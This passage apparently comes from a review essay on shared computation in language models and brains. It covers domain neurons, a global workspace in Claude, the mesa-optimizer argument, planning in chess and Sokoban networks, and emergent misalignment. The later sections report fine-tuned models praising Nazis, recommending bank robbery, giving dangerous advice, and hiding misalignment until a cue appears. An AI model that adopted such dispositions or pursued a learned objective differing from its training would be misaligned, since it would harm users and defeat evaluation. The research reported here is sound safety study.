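| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The pattern appeared in all six models. When Han and colleagues used an algorithm to group the tasks by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains. Code grouped with arithmetic and logic, as it does in the brain.

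The averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. Giving the four domains equal weight reduces the average within-domain loss from 25.9 to 19.1 points. Several formal tasks are also variants of one another, such as adding two numbers written in digits and adding two numbers written in words. Social reasoning is the weakest case, because its within-domain and cross-domain losses did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

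Tasks in the same domain might use the same neurons simply because their prompts share vocabulary. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by prompt similarity, using four measures of wording and meaning. The best of these groupings matched the four domains with a score of 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, while grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. Being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they accounted for prompt similarity, though much less strongly when they used the measure based on whole sentences.

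The analysis also covered GPT-2, which is good at the language tasks but fails nearly all the reasoning ones. For GPT-2, the analysis separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests that the finer divisions depend on the model being able to do the tasks. However, GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both prompts in a pair, so the method had little difference in processing to detect.

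### What the method leaves out

Attribution patching compares nearly identical prompts, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". A neuron that detects subtraction or tracks the instruction may be equally active on both and score zero, even if the model can't subtract without it. The method can therefore easily miss the shared control expected of a multiple-demand network.

Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Some of the neurons may help choose particular answers, such as numbers in arithmetic or emotions in social reasoning. Different domains tend to need different answers, so this could add to the separation between domains. The checks on prompt wording don't rule this out, because they compare only the questions.

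An index of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their selected neurons. Tasks in different domains share about 6%, far more than the 0.1% that random sets would share. The threshold for selecting neurons also matters a great deal. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons instead, the index was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. The clearest separation is therefore among the highest-scoring neurons, while many lower-scoring ones serve several domains.

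The ablation was also unusually harsh because Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative prompt, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, they compared this with setting the neurons to their average activation. Here are the losses in percentage points when the neurons came from another task in the same domain or from a task in another domain.

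| Domain of the neurons | Alternative values, same domain | Alternative values, other domains | Average values, same domain | Average values, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The difference between domains remains, but the damage is much smaller. Misleading signals in another physical task's neurons lowered the model's score by 14.9 points, while removing the information from those neurons lowered it by only 1.8. So the neurons influence the answer, but the model usually doesn't need them. This is weaker than the lesion evidence from people, in whom damage to the language areas can severely impair language.

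Han and colleagues' "language" neurons also differ from the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues found. Removing AlKhamissi and colleagues' units made the model produce gibberish, but intervening on Han and colleagues' neurons hardly affected reasoning, so the model must still have been able to read the questions. Contrasting "stand" with "stands" identifies neurons that choose a word form, while contrasting sentences with non-words identifies much broader machinery. Neither set alone is a good equivalent of the human language network.

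This is good evidence that language models have some machinery specific to each domain, especially for language and formal reasoning. The method was poorly suited to finding general machinery, so it provides only weak evidence that the models lack it.

### A common channel between processes

When a problem needs several specialised parts, they must exchange information. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel and a limited workspace whose contents all of them can read. In this theory, people are conscious of information, meaning they can report it and reason with it, when it enters the workspace.

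In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched Anthropic's Claude models for something similar to the brain's proposed global workspace. They do not claim that the models have subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the global workspace theory of the brain, comment on this work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They note that the report changed partly in response to their queries.

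Gurnee and colleagues first needed a way to identify what the model is in a position to say. For each layer ℓ, they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and h_final is the stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Combining J_ℓ with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. If the activity points strongly in the "spider" direction, the model is disposed to output "spider" now or later, even if it never does.

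In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. Together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, so most of what the model represents lies outside this "J-space".

The J-space affects the model's answers more than its size suggests. The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction in the middle layers changes the answer to "6". In another test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in the same way while the model answered several questions about France. This one swap changed the capital, language and continent to China's, so several different operations use the same representation of the country.

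The replacement produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling the replacement's strength raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't correspond to single words.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space has a special role or whether any representation of the concept would work as well. For 90 two-step questions, they found the direction that represents the unstated intermediate concept, such as China, without using J_ℓ, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, although that part held only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the outside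 part worked in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the concept's J-space activity fixed.

The model can use some information without reading it from the J-space. When it read a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made it report that the passage was French and name Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

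Suppressing the strongest J-space directions had similarly uneven effects on 14 tasks. Multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text were almost unaffected. Performance on multi-step reasoning, translation and summarising fell well below that of a smaller Claude model. Performance on mathematics dropped less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

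Gurnee and colleagues describe the spared tasks as automatic, and suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. Under that definition, no automatic task could depend on the J-space. Tests like the Spanish passage provide stronger evidence, since they show the same information having different effects depending on what the model has to do with it.

Separate modules can share a channel. The operations that look up a country's capital and its continent could use different neurons and still read "France" from the same direction. The shared component would then be a format for exchanging information, not a general procedure for answering questions. Suppressing the channel can harm many tasks even if each has its own module.

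Gurnee and colleagues don't show that the processes around the channel are modules. Han and colleagues' results make it more plausible that they are, but the two groups studied different models with different methods. Applying both methods to one model would show whether domain-specific neurons read from and write to the J-space.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In the brain, long connections take up space and energy, which favours putting neurons that work together close to one another. The neurons in an MLP block have no comparable location. Shuffling them along with their connections would not change the model's outputs. Han and colleagues found neurons for all four domains mostly in the same middle and late layers, so these models have no counterpart to a region on one side of the brain.

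A stroke destroys neighbouring brain tissue whatever its function, while an ablation can remove neurons scattered throughout a model, selected for their effect on one task. An ablation can therefore reveal functional divisions that no stroke would. The brain may also have such divisions. Saha and colleagues note that imaging has found no reliable separation between grammar and meaning at the level of voxels in the human language network, but a separation could exist among smaller groups of neurons or in patterns across them.

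The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Keeping most neurons quiet saves some of it, and specialisation may partly be a way to keep them quiet. A standard language model performs the same calculations however many of its neurons are active, so Han and colleagues reasonably conclude that modules can develop without a need to save energy. They suggest that modules instead prevent different computations from interfering with each other during processing and learning, but did not test this explanation.

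The similarity between brains and models has been compared to echolocation, which bats and whales evolved separately. If two unrelated systems arrive at the same solution, the problem probably favours it. But language models are much less independent of brains than bats are of whales, because they learn from text that people wrote. That text reflects how people divide up the world, including which subjects they discuss together. The six models also have similar architectures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six unrelated systems.

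Brains and models also acquire their organisation differently. A brain region's function may depend on inherited structure as well as experience, while a model starts from random weights. Human development is flexible, though, and where a function is located evidently matters less than whether it develops at all. Some people have language mainly in the right hemisphere with no apparent disadvantage, and some who lose a hemisphere early in life develop nearly normal abilities with the other.

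Finally, Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains using what neuroscientists know about each brain network, but many of the tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner. They propose using language models to predict which brain network a new task will engage. Correct predictions for tasks that could belong to either of two domains would be stronger evidence that language models and the brain share a common organisation than recovering four domains chosen in advance.

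## From shared machinery to learned search

After the findings on which parts of a network several tasks share, Hubinger and colleagues' argument about mesa-optimizers addresses what those parts do. They expect diverse training to favour search, because a network that searches can find a good action in situations absent from training. Their model of this argument is simple enough to work through with numbers, and the result depends heavily on what one assumes about sharing.

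### Dividing a training budget

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies that remain as candidates. Picking one policy out of eight takes three bits. The base optimizer has P bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps, and it can spend them in two ways. It can tune heuristics for each of N instances of the environment, or it can build a network that does x bits of searching by itself in whatever instance it faces. Building that network costs f(x) bits. Only the remaining bits go into tuning, and the N instances have to split them, while the search applies in full to every instance. Each instance therefore gets

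(P − f(x)) / N + x

The argument assumes that training picks the x that makes this total largest.

As an illustration with made-up values, let P = 1,000 and f(x) = x². The best x is then N/2, as long as f(x) does not exceed P. With ten instances, x is 5. Tuning contributes (1,000 − 25)/10 = 97.5 bits and search contributes 5, for a total of 102.5. Without search the total would be 100, so search adds little.

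With 100 instances, the best x would be 50, but that requires 2,500 bits. x can be at most √1,000, or 31.6, with 1,000 bits. The base optimizer then uses no bits on heuristics, and the total is 31.6, compared with 10 without search.

Whether search helps depends heavily on f. With f(x) = x², the first bits of search require almost no optimization, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. Suppose that this adds a fixed 200 bits to f(x). Search then lowers the total at ten instances and raises it only above about 28. Even above that number, gradient descent may not find search, because it takes small steps that each reduce the loss, and the first 200 bits bring no improvement.

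A network also has limited time to compute its answer. If it can do at most 8 bits of search, the total at 100 instances is 17.4 instead of 31.6.

### Two assumptions about sharing

In the model, every instance needs its own policy. Suppose instead that the 100 instances fall into five families, and that heuristics tuned for one member work for the whole family. The base optimizer then has only five sets of heuristics to tune, so N is effectively 5. The best x falls to 2.5, and the total is 201.25 with search and 200 without it.

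The other assumption is that f doesn't depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that search is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment, though they concede that f will depend somewhat on the environment. A searcher has to predict what its actions will do, and it needs some idea of which options to try first. The tree search in a chess program would also work for shogi, but the program would have to learn shogi's moves and what a good shogi position looks like.

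If search needs its own model of each instance, it might use f(x) = 0.1N · x² of the budget. At ten instances, this is the same as before. At 100, the best x is still 5, and the total is 12.5, compared with 10 without search. The best x stays at 5 up to 400 instances, where search uses the whole budget. Beyond that, the best x declines.

| Assumptions | Best x | Total with search | Total without |
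|---|---|---|---|
| 10 distinct instances | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 100 distinct instances | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |
| 100 instances in five families | 2.5 | 201.25 | 200 |
| 100 distinct instances, each with its own model | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |

In the last row, search still raises the total by 25%, compared with 2.5% at ten instances. The increase is larger because the heuristics have become worse, not because the network searches more.

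Different experiments test different parts of the model:

| Evidence | Part of the model it bears on |
|---|---|
| Training on one task improves another, or tasks reuse the same heuristics | Whether instances need distinct policies, which sets the effective N |
| How much a network must learn anew to plan in a second task | Whether f grows with N |
| The number of layers, recurrence, and gains from extra computing time | The upper limit on x |
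| Interventions on a network's representation of future actions | Whether x is above zero |

Most of the findings about shared computation belong in the first row. When reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a model's science score, for example, the two domains were evidently not dividing the training between them, as Hubinger and colleagues assume in their model. The domain modules in language models also look more like families than like 46 unrelated policies. But such findings are hard to turn into a value for N. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague, because an environment can be divided into instances at several levels of detail.

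There is less evidence on whether f grows with N. ScaleZero used the same tree search in all its games but had to learn predictions for each, which fits the idea that the search algorithm is general but relies on task-specific knowledge. But its programmers supplied the search, so it doesn't show what learning to search would require.

### Reuse, generality and search

A network can reuse components without having a general procedure, as the small recurrent networks that combined motifs did. A general procedure also doesn't have to involve search. For example, a person can get out of any maze whose walls are all connected by keeping one hand on the wall. This rule works in new mazes without comparing routes, whereas search involves considering several routes, predicting where each one leads and choosing the one that scores best.

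Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on whether a system searches internally, not on whether it succeeds. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Likewise, neither high overlap between circuits nor good performance on new tasks shows that a network searches. Showing that requires evidence that the network represents possible actions and their consequences, and that changing these representations changes what it does.

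Search doesn't require generality across tasks. A planner could work well in one game and be useless in any other because it contains that game's rules.

### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search can be a compact way to store a complicated policy, because the network can store a method for working out what to do instead of storing what to do in each situation. Base optimizers tend to favour simple solutions, either because developers penalise complexity or because of the network's architecture.

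This argument applies even without a diverse environment. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training on one long maze. In an example with invented numbers, listing the turns at 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits, while a program that finds a path through any maze might take 2,000. A strong enough preference for short descriptions would favour the program, even though training required solving only one maze. If the maze had only 500 junctions, the list would be shorter than the program.

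The shortest description still doesn't have to involve search. If the hand-on-the-wall rule works in this maze, it probably takes fewer bits than a path-finding program. If the route repeats one sequence of 100 turns, the network can store that sequence once and reuse it.

The amount of task-specific knowledge matters here too. Suppose a searcher takes the same 300 units as the general procedure in the ten-task count, but 50 units per task instead of 2, because it needs a model of each task. For ten tasks, it would need 800 units, compared with 740 for reused components and 1,000 for a library of specialists. For 100 tasks, it would need 5,300, compared with 1,640 and 10,000. In both cases, the searcher is smaller than the library but larger than the reused components.

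It is also unclear how strongly gradient descent favours compact solutions. The small ReLU networks described earlier learned whatever solution they could learn fastest, which was not always the simplest. Hubinger and colleagues note that evolution has to specify a brain through a limited amount of DNA, which forces some compression, while deep learning sets each weight directly.

A network that must answer quickly does better with heuristics prepared during training than with search. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on computing time to discourage mesa-optimizers, although they expect a penalty on description length to favour them. A standard transformer's fixed number of layers acts as a strict time limit. Hubinger and colleagues consider a recurrent network more likely to learn search because it can keep intermediate results and continue computing at the next step.

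### Look-ahead in a chess network

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a standard reinforcement-learning agent that learned to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, allows a partial test of this idea. It normally combines a conventional search program with a neural network that suggests moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search program. The network processes each position once, through 15 layers, and still achieves a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

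The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so Jenner and colleagues could patch activations one square at a time. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White gives up a knight, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. The rook's move is the third in the sequence, but the network has to choose only the first.

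For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activations at the square where the third move would land with activations from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the squares not directly involved in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

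One attention head carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting that single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could read the third move's destination from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random weights.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied 609 puzzles with two possible lines. Disrupting the squares used in one line often made the network choose the other, which is closer to search. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though a probe's accuracy was low at that distance. Patching the opponent's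 moves had no significant direct effect, although probes could detect some information about them, so it is unclear how the network takes the opponent's replies into account.

Even within chess, look-ahead appears to consist of components that the network uses in some kinds of position and not in others. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the next move lands on a different square. Other heads matter when all three moves land on the same square. When the opponent replies on a different square, no single head has a strong effect. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the network processes several tactical considerations in parallel.

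Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the network would output if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different, usually quieter, move. Under the same selection criteria, the network solved 23,601. Patching showed that the third move's square still mattered in the puzzles the network got wrong, so look-ahead was working in them.

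Sandmann and colleagues attribute these errors to learned preferences for safe play. When they shifted the network's activity so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. But with the same shift, the network solved about a third of the puzzles in another set that no layer had solved before. The shift may work partly by making the network more willing to sacrifice pieces, which is often the right answer in a puzzle.

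Leela's network was trained to predict how often a search program would examine each move, so it was rewarded for anticipating the results of search. Although it was not instructed to look ahead internally, it still supports the 2019 prediction less strongly than a network trained only on winning and losing would.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban provides a clearer example. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a recurrent network that learns the game from rewards alone. It has no built-in search or model of what its actions do.

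Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes on the network's internal representations to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the network replaced some that turned out to be blocked. Editing the representations changed what the agent did, so they were not just by-products of its decisions.

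Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan inside the network that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it pushes a box. These findings fit the expectation that recurrence makes search easier to learn.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the algorithm in the weights. The network has 96 channels, each a map of the grid. In 59 of them, a high activation on a square means a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%,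 so the difference isn't mainly due to the number of channels.

Suppose a box is on square 2 of a row and its target is on square 5. The network first marks "push right" on square 2 and on square 4, just before the target. Small sets of weights called plan-extension kernels then spread these marks along the row until they meet at square 3. If square 3 is a wall, it gets a negative value instead. The same kernels spread that value back to square 2 and erase the mark there, so a different direction can replace it. When two routes remain possible, their directions inhibit each other until one dominates. In one level, both routes stayed active after Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections responsible for this inhibition.

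Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers extend it. After they multiplied the plan-extension kernels by 1.4, a network trained on 10 × 10 grids solved a 40 × 40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer whose learned values differ from its training reward. Training subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the activations that represent a route don't decrease with its length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

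The evidence that this network plans is very good. It is less certain that the network fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The activations act like scores for parts of a route, with positive values near targets and negative ones at obstacles. But the preference for short routes comes from how fast the marks spread, and no score represents it. Hubinger and colleagues also noted that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

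### Diversity within one game

A network evidently doesn't need to train on many tasks to learn to plan, since the chess and Sokoban networks each learned a single game. This is consistent with the model, because N counts instances rather than tasks. A chess player constantly faces new positions, and each Sokoban level needs its own solution. Hubinger and colleagues had this in mind when they gave chess as an example of a task that favours search.

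Hubinger and colleagues used the argument to suggest that developers might avoid mesa-optimizers by building many narrow systems instead of one general one. The Sokoban networks count against this suggestion, because they learned to plan even though they play only one game. Restricting a system to one subject may not help if the situations within that subject still vary a lot.

A direct test would be to train copies of the Sokoban network on 1, 100 and 100,000 levels for the same number of steps, then look for plan-extension kernels in each copy. If the kernels appeared only in copies trained on many levels, that would support the diversity argument. If they also appeared after training on one long and complicated level, that would support the compression argument.

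The Sokoban network also provides some evidence on whether f grows with the number of games. Its kernels encode what happens when a box moves one square up, down, left or right. In a game where boxes slide until they hit something, these kernels would predict the wrong result, but the mutual inhibition between routes might still be useful. Training one network on both games and comparing the kernels would show how much of a planner must be relearned for each game.

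### When a planning component would be enough

If large networks mostly work by combining reused components, one of those components could be a planner. Reuse therefore doesn't necessarily make mesa-optimizers less likely. It seemed to in the example with five families because that example assumed that the shared components were heuristics.

If one of the eight components in the ten-task count does planning, about half the tasks will depend on plans that it selects. A new task can also use the component without repeating the work of building it, which is the term f(x) in the model. Reuse therefore reduces the work of building search, as it does for heuristics.

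A component like this would be enough to raise the concern about mesa-objectives. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger argued that once a model selects among many options by some criterion, the criterion has become "an objective of sorts". This argument applies whether or not the rest of the network also searches.

The planner might even come from a task that doesn't require planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict people has to represent how people choose between options, and could reuse that machinery to make its own choices.

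The reply is good, but it doesn't show how much such a component would control. In the chess network, other preferences often override the move that look-ahead finds. A planner may also apply a different criterion in each task, such as checkmate in chess and boxes on targets in Sokoban. If so, sharing the planner wouldn't give the network one goal for every task.

The chess and Sokoban results also can't show that several tasks would share a planner, because each network was trained on only one game. Ablating parts of a network trained on both games could test this. If removing one set of parts stopped the network from planning in both games but left it able to make simple captures and obvious pushes, the two games would share a planning component.

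## One learned objective or many

A network may use the same planner for several tasks but pursue a different objective in each. It could also answer medical and programming questions with separate computations and still have one tendency, such as misleading the user, that affects both. Evidence that tasks share computation therefore doesn't settle whether they share an objective.

### Four combinations

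Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes. All the doors in training are red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, the agent may head for the red objects.

Suppose the same network also learns a game of pushing boxes onto targets, and these targets are red during training too. It might learn to seek red things in both games, or to seek them only in the maze and pursue the intended aim in the box game. The table shows what would happen in each case when the colours change.

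| | One aim in both games | A separate aim in each game |
|---|---|---|
| One shared planner | Plans well towards red things in both games, and perhaps in a third | Fails only in the maze, but finds good routes to the wrong objects |
| Separate skills | Seeks red things in both games, as well as its skill in each allows | Fails only in the maze, and a third game gets neither the aim nor the skill |

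A shared aim affects how many tasks go wrong. A shared planner affects how capably the network pursues a wrong aim in unfamiliar situations.

Whether a network has one aim or several depends partly on how one writes it down, since "seek red things in mazes and fill targets in the box game" could count as a single objective. One can write the score of an outcome x in context c as

U(x, c) = Σₖ gₖ(c) · uₖ(x)

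Here uₖ is one of the network's objectives, and gₖ(c) is how strongly context c activates it. A network with a single objective has the same g in every context, while in a network with many, each gₖ is large in some contexts and near zero in others. The practical question is what values gₖ takes in contexts that training didn't cover.

### What different theories expect

Hubinger and colleagues treat the mesa-objective as the criterion that the whole network uses, and stress that a mesa-optimizer is not a small agent inside a larger system. They distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient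 for this.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an alternative called shard theory. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley, they regard human values as context-activated influences on decisions. If seeing a friend smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend, and those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. A LessWrong overview, *shard theory*, applies the same idea to artificial networks. In a 2023 interview with Pope, AXRP contrasted "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with a mixture of desires that depend on context.

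*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives shard theory some support. The network was trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others.

Three distances predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps. A planner that only weighed route length would ignore straight-line distance, so being close to the cheese seems to have a separate influence on the choice. However, this evidence comes from one network with two candidate targets, and the predictions were only moderately accurate.

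Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that developers could provide general capabilities through many AI services, each with a bounded task, without building a single agent with its own goals. Hubinger and colleagues cite this proposal when they suggest building many narrow systems, which they call task restriction.

Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) distinguishes a task-based approach to building capable systems, in which developers train a system for each task, from a generalization-based approach, in which they train one system broadly and it handles new tasks with little or no further training. Ngo expects the second approach to matter most for work like running a company, where there is too little data to train on the task directly.

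Many current services combine the two routes, because developers fine-tune a broadly trained model for a narrow job. Such a service may look limited to that job while its aims, or at least its dispositions, come from the general model.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment.

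*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so insecure code alone was not enough. The effect seemed to depend on the model giving users bad code that they had not asked for.

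*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on bad advice in any of eight domains, including law, health and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice did not change in this way.

The effect also occurs in smaller open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four of them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. These models gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions 16.7% to 35.0% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for controls trained on good advice.

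However, some models hardly change. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the training domain. They expressed each change as a share of the possible increase, so a rise from 50% to 70% counts as 0.4. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The training method did not update parts of most layers in Qwen3.8-27B, which may explain its near-zero result.

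### Shared features and shared heads

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find directions in GPT-4o's activity that became more active after training on bad advice. The most influential one, which they call the "toxic persona", also responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this direction to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed them.

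Their explanation is that the model learned to represent many characters during pretraining. Strengthening a malicious or careless character lowers the fine-tuning loss by making bad car advice more likely, but it also brings out that character's other behaviour. This resembles the neural race, in which shared pathways learn fastest.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code seems to have given it both a general disposition toward misaligned answers and a narrower habit of writing insecure code. Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned model further on either secure code or correct health advice, and about 35 small training steps on either one nearly eliminated its misaligned answers. But after longer training, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

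Tests of this quick recovery need to control for answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that 40 examples of good financial advice appeared to restore alignment in Qwen2.5-14B, and that further bad advice no longer undid it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They also found that changes in the fine-tuned weights that earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment didn't consistently track behaviour.

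Independently trained models may also depend on the same parts. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, made three copies of a three-billion-weight model and trained each on a different kind of harmful advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the model's activity in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model. Here are the percentages of misaligned answers:

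| Training | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The test used only nine prompts, but the replacements clearly affected the financial and sports copies. The medical copy still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time, so other parts of the model contribute too. Ranking the heads of a copy trained on harmless advice would show whether the same three heads stand out after any fine-tuning. Because all three copies started from the same model, the result suggests that different kinds of bad advice strengthen something already in that model.

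### More than one disposition

If a single "evil" setting controlled bad behaviour, every kind would increase together. Domingues and colleagues tested this by comparing their measurements of eight behaviours with the usual score, which is the share of misaligned answers to eight standard questions. The score left 40.5% of the variation across the eight behaviours unexplained. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

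Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a score of zero on the standard questions, but discrimination still rose by 0.18. The standard score was worst at predicting deception and sycophancy.

The score still explains about 60% of the variation. This could indicate a large common component, or it could mean that some models are easier to change than others in every respect. Comparing the profiles of different fine-tuned versions of the same model would help distinguish between these explanations.

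Experiments on internal features also suggest that there are several related dispositions. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, the model recommended more illegal acts but did not make more factual errors. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. In one of Vetter and colleagues' models, three features produced three different kinds of misalignment on the same prompt, including declarations of megalomania and moralising about gender roles. Features chosen at random almost never had such effects, so the differences are not just a side effect of disturbing the model.

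*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. The model's activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards.

### Dispositions that need a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can pass the standard test and still be misaligned when a prompt resembles its training data. They trained a model on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the standard questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. They also tested other kinds of training with suitable cues. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers.

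| Model and training | Standard questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, secure code | near zero | near zero |

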